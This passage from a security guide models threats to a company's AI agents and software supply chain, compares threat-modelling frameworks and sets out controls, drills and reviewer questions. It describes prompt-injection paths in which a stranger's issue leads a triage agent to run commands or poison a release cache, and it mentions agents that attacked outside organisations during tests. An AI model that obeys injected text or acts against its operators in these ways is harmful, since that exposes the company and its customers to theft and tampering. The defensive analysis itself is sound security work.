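### Borrowed authority

Microsoft defines elevation of privilege as manipulating a system to gain unauthorised privileges. When a stranger's issue leads the triage agent to run a command, nobody's permissions change, so an audit of accounts will find nothing wrong. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, calls this the confused deputy problem, which Fernhill's team has already encountered in its workflows.

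This is the weakest of the five objections. Security engineers have written about confused deputies since the 1980s, and the threat shows up under elevation of privilege once the diagram includes authority, as Fernhill's does with coloured arrows. The only new element is the agent's choice of how to combine its tools. A team that examines each tool separately will miss dangerous pairs, such as Acharya and Gupta's example of a file reader and an email sender.

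Checking combinations of tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten tools can call two different tools in 90 possible sequences and three in 720. Fernhill instead marks each tool by whether it can read private information and whether it can send information out, and looks closely at any agent that has both kinds.

### The component as the adversary

STRIDE prompts the team to ask what others could do to the triage agent, but not what the agent might do without interference. OWASP has an entry for this, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", but defines it in two ways. The main table describes harm that arises without direct malicious input, while a later passage describes attackers exploiting prompt injection or the model's own tendency to get around constraints. These need different defences, so a team that uses the entry should write down which one it means.

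Some of the entry's examples are weak too. One is a military drone that reportedly treated an operator's order to abort as an obstacle, but the officer who told that story in 2023 later called it a thought experiment. The agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in July 2026 are much better evidence, though those were tests of hacking ability.

Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat includes events that are not malicious, so Fernhill can list "the agent deletes another team's branch" without deciding whether the agent had any intention. Shostack includes treating a model as a person among his eight threats, partly because people then expect it to follow an instruction not to do something as an employee would.

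The remaining problem is whether to draw the model inside or outside the system. If the team draws it outside, they will distrust what it does but, as Jaal and Bahsi's criticism shows, miss the threats to it. Fernhill draws the weights as a data store and the running model as a process, then puts a trust boundary around the process alone. The team can then ask what somebody could do to the model and what the model could do to everything else.

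That boundary also matters for insiders. Jaal and Bahsi leave out any element that has no contact with anything across a boundary, because they assume everything in the same zone is secure. This is a sensible way to save time when modelling outside attackers, but it would remove from Fernhill's list the researcher who edits a colleague's training code.

### STRIDE-AI and the Berryville analysis

Researchers began adapting threat modelling to machine learning before agents became common. Mauri and Damiani (2022) set out STRIDE-AI in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*. The method borrows failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from military and aerospace engineering. For each asset, the team lists its functions, what those functions need from other assets, and the defects that could stop the functions working. It then matches the defects to STRIDE's categories.

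One question from Mauri and Damiani is what the asset must not do. For Fernhill's labelling model, a reasonable answer is that it must never mark a report of a security hole as "not urgent". That rule is one line of the missing specification, and researchers can test it with hundreds of invented reports that name different packages.

Mauri and Damiani demonstrated the method on a single application from a European research project. Jaal and Bahsi object that its diagrams do not follow the standard notation, that the link between diagram and threats is unclear, and that the technique is hard for security staff without a background in safety engineering. A team can use the method's questions without adopting the rest of it.

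The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning listed 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system and picked out the ten most important. Its later analysis of language models concentrates on training, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, which therefore recommends it mainly to companies that train a model. Fernhill trains an existing model further, so its researchers read the sections on data. The engineers who work with the triage agent would get little from the analysis.

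### MAESTRO, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data, through the software that runs the agent and the servers beneath it, to the wider market of agents it deals with. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that pass between layers. OWASP calls it a comprehensive extension to STRIDE but did not organise its own guide around it, because a full method can put newcomers off and MAESTRO also covers threats unrelated to agents. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the consultancy Bishop Fox, uses a flight-booking agent to show how the choice between the two methods depends on the design. If the agent is just another process reading an existing internal database, STRIDE is enough. MAESTRO becomes worth using as the design gets more complex.

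MITRE ATLAS starts from what attackers do, grouping their techniques under tactics such as gaining initial access. It also includes case studies from real incidents and security researchers' tests. It is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 and 42 for version 5.1.0 in November 2025. MITRE now publishes a new release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so a team should record which version it used.

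Each ATLAS technique has a maturity rating for the strength of the evidence behind it. The lowest, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Users can now filter by rating, which helps Fernhill avoid spending time on attacks shown only in research. The software consultancy Thoughtworks placed ATLAS in its "Assess" category in April 2026. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), Thoughtworks values it mainly as a shared vocabulary, because teams without one tend to overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

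OWASP publishes several easily confused lists. The best known covers any application built on a language model. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) third. OWASP (2025) also released a top ten for agents, after review by specialists from organisations including NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft.

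The guide *Agentic AI* is more useful for finding threats because it describes 17, numbered T1 to T17, with defences for each. It covers agent actions that cannot be explained from the logs (T8) and attackers who wear out the people meant to approve an agent's decisions (T10). Supply-chain compromise is the last entry and seems to be a late addition, since another passage still says that OWASP had not introduced a separate threat for it.

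None of the methods gives much help with the subjects that take up most of Fernhill's register.

| Method | Insiders | Repository permissions |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | People are one of its six kinds of asset, but the worked example is about data and models | Left to ordinary STRIDE |
| Berryville | A generic system has no particular staff | A generic system has no particular permissions |
| MAESTRO | No layer for the people who run the system | No layer for the repository |
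| ATLAS | Describes attackers' steps, and an employee can skip the early ones | Mostly left to ATT&CK, which it complements |
| OWASP's 17 threats | No entry for an employee misusing legitimate access | Entries for badly configured permissions and poisoned build environments, but none for who can change a workflow |
| PHANTOM-B | Left to ordinary security work | Left to ordinary security work |

These omissions are mostly deliberate, because the lists are meant to supplement standard methods and a company already has other ways to deal with employees and repositories. The omissions become dangerous when a team building an AI product uses only an AI list. Fernhill could have worked through all 17 of OWASP's threats without learning that its contractors could copy the weights.

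### What anyone has tested

Many researchers have tested the attacks on these lists. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that attacked agents and published their materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on a single agent through prompts, memory and tools. There was much less evidence on attacks that unfold over a long period, exploit the people working with an agent or spread between several agents. Requiring published materials may have excluded some of that work. Even so, OWASP's entries on groups of agents (T12 to T14) probably rest on thinner evidence than its entries on memory and tools (T1 and T2).

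Suppliers are another gap. Acharya and Gupta compared three benchmarks for agents that use tool servers against their own list of 23 kinds of attack. None of the benchmarks tested a compromised supplier or a hijacked dependency, although attackers did real harm through suppliers in 2026. They concluded that no single defence covered more than 34% of their list, and that their own combination of defences would cover 91%. Both percentages come from matching descriptions of defences to descriptions of attacks, without running the attacks, so a defence that "covers" an attack may still fail against it.

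Testing whether a list helps a team find threats is a different matter, and there the evidence is thin.

- **MAESTRO.** Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, cite an analysis that applied it to Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe taking it into an automated development pipeline, but Huang devised MAESTRO, so this is not an independent test.
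- **ATLAS.** Its case studies show that the techniques are real. Cunningham and Dotter also describe software that imitates prompt injection against a company's chatbot, so that defenders can rehearse. Neither shows that a team with ATLAS finds more threats than a team without it.
- **OWASP's threats.** The guide applies them to four example scenarios, and its authors were still preparing deliberately vulnerable agents to demonstrate them.
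- **Asset lists with attack trees.** *MATRA* (2026) begins with the harm to each asset and uses attack trees to estimate how likely it is in a particular system. Its developers tried it on OpenClaw, a real agent, though they were testing their own method.

None of this work had several teams apply different methods to the same AI system and count what each team missed. Scandariato and colleagues measured this for STRIDE on an ordinary website, and their students found about a third of the threats. Until somebody repeats the exercise with an AI agent, claims that one list is more complete than another are opinions. So are Shostack's ratings in his table comparing the effort and detail of rival methods. He rates the effort to learn MAESTRO "very high" and marks three other columns "not evaluated".

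His colleague Dandy writes in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that clients find the catalogues too academic to act on and full of threats that ordinary security work already covers, and that learning them takes a lot of effort. Her firm publishes PHANTOM-B, so she has a reason to prefer a short list. But the students who spent ten days on STRIDE still missed most of the threats, which suggests that more documentation would not help.

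### The combination Fernhill uses

The team keeps one diagram, with the caches, authority arrows and text arrows, and applies STRIDE to all of it. This includes elements that share a trust boundary, because an insider can reach them without crossing it. For insiders and repository permissions, the team relies on the backwards search of the permission graph, which does not depend on anyone thinking of the right threat category.

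The team then works through PHANTOM-B's eight items for each of its three models in use (the assistant, the triage agent and the coding agent), which takes 72 minutes at three minutes an item. For the assistant and the coding agent, which will keep tools, the team also goes through OWASP's 17 threats, except the three about groups of agents. The researchers apply STRIDE-AI's questions and the Berryville analysis to the training run. Last, the facilitator searches ATLAS for a case study that resembles each serious entry, so that nobody can dismiss the entry as imaginary. Fernhill puts off using MAESTRO until its agents begin to work with other companies' agents.

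In the 72 minutes, the team finds one threat that neither engineer had listed. PHANTOM-B's item on over-reliance prompts the product owner to ask who reads the issues marked "not urgent", and nobody does. A customer who reports a security hole in plain language could wait for months, even with no attacker involved and every permission set correctly. The team adds the threat to the register and assigns it to the product owner.

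## Ranking the paths, choosing controls and testing the result

Fernhill's register now has 61 open entries. The build engineer owns about half of them and can close perhaps three a week, so some will stay open for ten weeks. The team therefore has to decide which come first. Its only probabilities are guesses, like the 1% a year it used for compromised accounts, so it can't reliably rank threats by multiplying each one's probability by the damage it would cause.

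### High, medium and low

A common substitute is a grid, in which the team rates each threat low, medium or high for likelihood and again for harm. Suppose Fernhill counts anything under 10% a year as low likelihood, and any loss between $10,000 and $1 million as medium harm. A threat with a 1% chance of costing $20,000 has an expected cost of $200 a year. One with a 9% chance of costing $900,000 has an expected cost of $81,000. The grid puts both in the same square. It also ranks a threat with an 11% chance of costing $20,000 above both, although its expected cost of $2,200 is far below the second threat's.

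Some companies turn the ratings into numbers and multiply them, which does not help. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that two IT security scenarios with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost one thousand.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, strongly recommends grids because they are easy to use and let a company compare very different risks. When likelihood is too uncertain, the review suggests rating vulnerability instead. At Fernhill, that would mean asking how easily the existing controls could fail.

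The same review warns that describing a risk in more detail splits it into several risks, each rated lower. This is a serious problem for chained permissions. Fernhill could record "a contractor's account leads to the publishing token" as one entry, with low likelihood and high harm. It could also record four entries: contractors can edit the documentation repository, its workflows can read the bot token, the bot can write to the application repository, and workflows there can use the publishing token. The first three do no harm alone, so most people would rate them low and they would drop to the bottom of the register. Fernhill therefore uses the grid only for whole paths and for threats that stand alone, such as refund fraud.

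### Severity scores

Security teams often prioritise repairs by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A team can adjust a score for its own circumstances, but each score still covers only one flaw. OpenClaw's three flaws, each rated moderate or high, were worse together than any single rating suggested.

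Permission ratings have the same weakness. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) rates the permissions that a GitHub workflow's token can hold. It rates write access to code as critical and write access to issues as low, because someone who misused access to issues could post spam or try to deceive people. The low rating is fair for most repositories. But at Fernhill, an agent that could run commands read every issue, so a harmful workflow step with this permission could have rewritten an engineer's issue to mislead the agent.

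### Counting the paths a repair cuts

The third method needs no probabilities. The team lists the paths to an asset and counts how many of them each repair would cut. To see which repair it should have made first, Fernhill goes back to its map as it stood before any changes. Apart from the platform engineers, who run the releases, the map shows four ways to publish an altered package to the shops:

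- **Engineer.** An intruder with a product engineer's account runs an altered workflow from an unreviewed branch.
- **Contractor.** An intruder with a contractor's account does the same through the bot token.
- **Stranger.** An issue leads the triage agent to alter the cache that the release workflow restores.
- **Scanner.** A bad version of the vulnerability scanner reads the token during a release.

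| Repair | Paths cut | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a workflow can use the token | Engineer, contractor | 2 |
| Bot token limited to the documentation repository | Contractor | 3 |
| No commands for the triage agent | Stranger | 3 |
| Scanner in a job without secrets | Scanner | 3 |
| Approval at the registry | All four | 0 |

The last repair came from an entry the product engineer had written: "The registry publishes any package that arrives with a valid token." He had rated it low because a thief would need the token first, but each of the four paths gives the thief the token. All four fail if the registry holds the package until a person approves it.

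*Graphene* (2023) automates this kind of search. It builds attack graphs with the help of AI and looks for flaws that lie on several paths, then for a small set of flaws that touches every link in the graph. Covering every link is more than a defender needs, because breaking each path once is enough. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) proves that, in a simplified game between an attacker and a defender, the defender does best by guarding the smallest set of points that separates the attacker's start from the target.

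*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) works through an example from an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. The cheapest repair was to fix the flaw that let the agent in, but that would have left other ways in open. Securing the service that issues login certificates would have blocked more attack paths, because misusing that service was the most common step across them.

Counting paths has weaknesses too, since it treats a path open to one person the same as a path open to 30. On the map of the model weights, five indirect paths start from staff accounts. Limiting the bot token cuts three of them, more than any other repair, but takes only the ten contractors off the list of people who can copy the weights. Correcting the cloud role's trust policy cuts two paths and takes 30 product engineers off the list. Fernhill therefore counts both paths and people, and gives more weight to people when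 stolen accounts are the main worry.

The count is also only as accurate as the map, and if one repair cuts every path, an attacker has to defeat only that repair. Fernhill puts approval at the registry first but still makes the other four repairs.

### Controls against the three ways in

| Control | Insiders | Suppliers | Repository access | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Ends access that people no longer need | Makes stolen keys useless within hours | Leaves fewer permanent secrets to read | Misuse before the credential expires |
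| Approval at the registry | Stops one person releasing alone, if approvers cannot start releases | Stops a harmful build tool publishing by itself | An altered workflow can only submit a package | An approver who does not check the package |
| Isolated build machines | Little effect on people who may start builds | Harmful code cannot wait for the next job | Low-trust jobs cannot alter a release | Harmful code inside the release job |
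| Limits on outgoing connections | Blocks uploads to personal accounts from company machines | Harmful code cannot reach its author's server | The same for an altered workflow | Theft through services that the company allows |
| Fixed versions and a waiting period | None | Stops most bad updates | Keeps new outside code out of workflows | A flaw that nobody finds in time |
| Replacing every secret at once | Ends the use of passwords a leaver knew | Ends the use of stolen keys | The same | Data already taken |

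There is little evidence of how much these controls reduce real attacks. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) come closest to a general ranking in *Closing the Chain*. They read 106 reports on three incidents: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j, a flaw in a widely used logging component. They extracted 114 attack techniques and matched them to 73 tasks that ten security frameworks recommend. The highest-scoring tasks were role-based access control, system monitoring and boundary protection, such as firewalls. Most of the top ten were ordinary security measures, not specific to supply chains.

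This ranking shows which controls address the techniques attackers used, but not whether companies that had the controls suffered less. Hamer and colleagues also found three useful tasks missing from all ten frameworks, including arranging to share information with other organisations during an attack, so a company could follow every framework and still have gaps. Data on whether the controls reduce harm may take years to gather, because controls for components and build systems were still at an early stage of adoption, according to *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), which is based on interviews with 61 practitioners at nine organisations.

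Credential expiry matters because leaked secrets can keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that when the company retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but academic research has also found that leaks persist. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on websites stayed public for an average of 12 months, and that only about 10% disappeared in the first month. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to almost everyone who found it.

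Expiry does not stop an attacker from using a credential while it is still valid. Moazen and colleagues describe a 2026 attack in which harmful packages took a workflow job's temporary token and used it to save stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. GitHub cancels such tokens when the job ends, so the attackers used them while the job was running.

Short-lived credentials therefore need narrow permissions too. Moazen and colleagues analysed 12,915 jobs in popular repositories and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed. GitHub grants permissions to a whole job, so a step that only lists changed files can also use a permission meant for another step. Their experimental system, Granite, grants permissions to each step separately. It removed write access from about 83% of the steps that held it and blocked all ten kinds of misuse they reproduced. Steps took 7.9% longer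 on average. These are laboratory results on a company's own runners, and Granite does not protect other secrets, such as a publishing token.

npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, has offered release approval since May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a package waits in a queue, where nobody can install it, until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. Approval at the registry can stop a thief who uploads a package directly with a stolen token, as happened to Cline, provided that no credential allowed to publish directly remains in use. Approval inside GitHub does not prevent such an upload.

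A company can let its workflows publish packages with short-lived identity tokens by writing a configuration for each workflow it trusts. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package can have several configurations, and a workflow needs to match only one. A strict configuration therefore does not restrict a loose one that somebody has forgotten. GitHub recommends limiting every configuration to submitting packages for approval.

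Fernhill has a second clean machine rebuild the package from the reviewed source, without caches, and the approver compares the fingerprints of the two copies. This would expose code that came from a poisoned cache, provided that the build gives identical results each time.

**Isolated build machines.** Rebuilding the runners after every job protects one job from another, but it doesn't protect the release job if attackers change its instructions. In March, attackers changed Trivy's release instructions, and a fresh machine that existed only for that job built the malicious version they published.

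Separate systems seem to have done better. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) says there is no sign that the attack affected the company's commercial product, which it builds without GitHub or shared secrets. The commercial product also takes in changes from the open-source version late and after a security review, so the delay may have helped as much as the separation. This is the company's assessment of its own product.

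**Limits on outgoing connections.** An attacker has to get stolen secrets off the machine. Robert writes in *GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* that runners can often reach the whole internet. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans that include network limits for runners. A company with its own runners can set limits now, and Fernhill allows its build machines to contact only GitHub, the registry and the local copy of approved packages.

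If such limits kept the Trivy malware from reaching its own server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the secrets there. A build that depends on GitHub cannot block connections to it. Aqua Security notes that this fallback in the altered GitHub action needed a personal access token and would have failed with the job's default token. Fernhill therefore bans personal tokens from its workflows, which makes the network limit more useful.

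### Replacing every secret at once

The attack on Trivy also shows why a company should replace all its secrets at once. The maintainers took a few days to replace their credentials after the earlier break-in, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new ones, according to their advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026).

The maintainers removed the harmful versions published on 19 March, but three days later two more appeared on Docker Hub, a registry for container images, and stayed there for about ten hours. The attackers had used separately compromised Docker Hub credentials, so cleaning up GitHub could not have stopped them.

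Suppose Fernhill has 40 secrets and replaces 39. If the last one allows an intruder to edit a workflow that can read the others, the work has achieved nothing. The company therefore needs a list of every secret, with what it unlocks, what would stop working without it and who can revoke it. The plan has five steps:

1. Copy the logs to a safe place, then stop all workflows, agents and scheduled jobs.
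2. Remove any keys, roles or accounts that the intruder added in the cloud.
3. Revoke every secret on the list and end all open logins.
4. Create new secrets from a machine the intruder could not have reached.
5. Try each old secret, confirm that it fails, and only then restart the workflows.

The list has to include test systems. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) points out that a credential added during a build ends up in every environment that ran the build. A company that replaces it only on its live servers leaves a working copy, perhaps on a test server that nobody monitors.

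Fernhill estimates that this plan would take the assistant offline for about two hours, leaving shops' customers waiting for replies. Fear of an outage often delays the replacement of secrets, and GitGuardian blames it for the number of old secrets that still work. Fernhill therefore replaces only the leaked secret if it opens only one service. If the intruder could have read or created other secrets, Fernhill replaces them all, and the head of security can order this without asking the chief executive.

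### Testing the threat model

A threat model makes claims about what will stop whom, and the team can check many of them.

Fernhill first replays a published incident. The register already contains answers to the attack on Cline, so Fernhill chooses an incident that nobody used when writing it. Moazen and colleagues summarise a suitable case from March 2025, when attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a shared component that lists the files a change affects. The attackers redirected several of its version tags to harmful code, which printed credentials from the build machine into workflow logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

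For each step, the team asks what would have stopped the attack at Fernhill and what evidence supports the answer. The scanner is pinned to a fingerprint, but the build engineer finds two other shared components that the workflows still reference by version tag. The publishing token would have been safe because test jobs cannot read it. A key for a testing service would have appeared in a public log, and nobody would have noticed, because the team reads the list of workflow runs each week but not the logs. The replay takes 90 minutes and adds three entries to the register.

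The team also checks whether anyone could redirect Fernhill's own version tags, and finds no rule against it. GitHub can freeze a release so that nobody can alter it. Trivy's maintainers credit this setting with protecting the one tag of 77 in their GitHub action that the attackers left alone. Aqua Security's analysis instead suggests that the attackers left it alone because it already pointed to the code they had used as their starting point. Fernhill turns the setting on because it takes little effort, but the Trivy case is not strong evidence that it works.

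Somebody tries to cross each barrier in the register in a way that can do no damage, because a setting can look correct and still not work. For example, the build engineer copies the release workflow, replaces the publishing token with a worthless marker value, and runs the copy from an unreviewed branch. If the job can read the marker, the barrier has failed.

He then runs the same copy from the main branch with approval, which should let the job read the marker. Without this second run, he could mistake a typo in the test for a working barrier. The head of security agrees to each test in writing, and nobody uses customers' data or another company's systems. Testing a barrier that depends on a model's behaviour takes hundreds of attempts instead of one.

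*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends different kinds of evidence for different layers of an AI system, and the scanner it describes labels findings as verified, inferred or based on a version number. Fernhill similarly labels its barriers "tried", "read from the settings" or "assumed". Of the 48 barriers in the register, the team has tried 19, read 21 from the settings and assumed eight. The team will test the eight assumed barriers next, starting with those on the most paths.

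**Comparing granted with effective access.** For each important asset, the identity manager compares the access list with the latest search of the permission graph. Before the repairs, the count for the weights was six on the list and 60 in the search. Both should now be six. Any difference needs an explanation or a repair. She also compares the permissions granted to each workflow job with those it uses, as recorded by a GitHub tool. She checks with the owner before removing a permission that seems unused, because a job that runs once a quarter can look idle in a two-week record.

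**Rehearsing the loss of the publishing token.** Fernhill's move to approval at the registry makes its permanent publishing token unnecessary. The team has to revoke the token anyway, so it does this as a drill. At ten o'clock on a Tuesday, the facilitator announces that the token has appeared on a public website. The token stops working 50 minutes later. The team spends 35 of those minutes finding somebody who can log in to the registry, because only the build engineer has an account and he is on a train. When he logs in, he also finds a second token, made for a test two years earlier, that still works.

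Fifty minutes is tolerable, but Thoughtworks reports that attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy and LiteLLM within hours. Fernhill gives a second person an account at the registry and aims for 15 minutes next time. The next drill will start with the theft of an approver's registry account, which is now the most useful target for an attacker. Thoughtworks also advises practising how to isolate an affected computer and preserve the evidence, so a later drill will start with a harmful editor extension.

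### When to reopen the threat model

Each register entry already has a "reopen when" field. Some events affect so many entries that the team lists them separately:

- a new agent, tool or supplier, or wider permissions for an existing one
- a new version of a model, because the success rates measured on the old one may no longer apply
- a change to a default setting at GitHub, the registry or the cloud provider
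- an incident at a supplier, or at a company with a similar system
- a failed test, or an attack that nearly worked
- a new kind of customer, such as a government

After an outside incident, an organisation should check more than the component at fault. After the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, found that only a few of its projects used the affected component. It still decided to disable a whole group of outside components it had previously allowed, according to its *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026).

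A threat model also needs updating when security improves. When GitHub restricted the cache in June, some of Fernhill's entries became out of date, and further work on them would have wasted time. After each change, Fernhill reopens only the affected entries, which usually takes less than an hour. It also reviews the whole model once a year in case it missed a change.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

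A reviewer who did not take part in the exercise can learn a lot from the team's answers to a few questions. Good answers include names, dates and numbers, and in some of them the team admits a weakness.

| Question | An answer that should satisfy | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause a release to reach customers? | "These 11 people and two workflows, according to last night's search" | "Only the release team has the token" |
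| How many people can copy the weights? | "Six have permission and eight can do it; we are closing the gap" | "Six, according to the access list" |
| Which step do most attack paths need? | "Publication, so it has two separate controls" | "We fix the flaws with the highest scores first" |
| Which barriers have you tried to cross? | "Nineteen, and two of them failed" | "All our controls are in place" |
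| What can a supplier's bad update do on its first day? | "Nothing, because we wait a week, and urgent fixes get a separate check" | "We use only reputable suppliers" |
| Whose text do your agents read, and what can they do next? | "Anybody's, so this agent can only suggest a label" | "The prompt tells them to ignore suspicious instructions" |
| How long would it take to replace every secret? | "Two hours and ten minutes when we last rehearsed it" | "We change our passwords every 90 days" |
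| Which employee could do serious harm alone? | "A platform engineer, though a separate log would record it" | "We trust our staff" |
| What have you chosen not to defend against? | "A state attack on the publishing system; the chief executive signed the entry" | "Nothing is out of scope" |
| What last changed the threat model? | "The drill in which we found a forgotten token" | "The annual review" |
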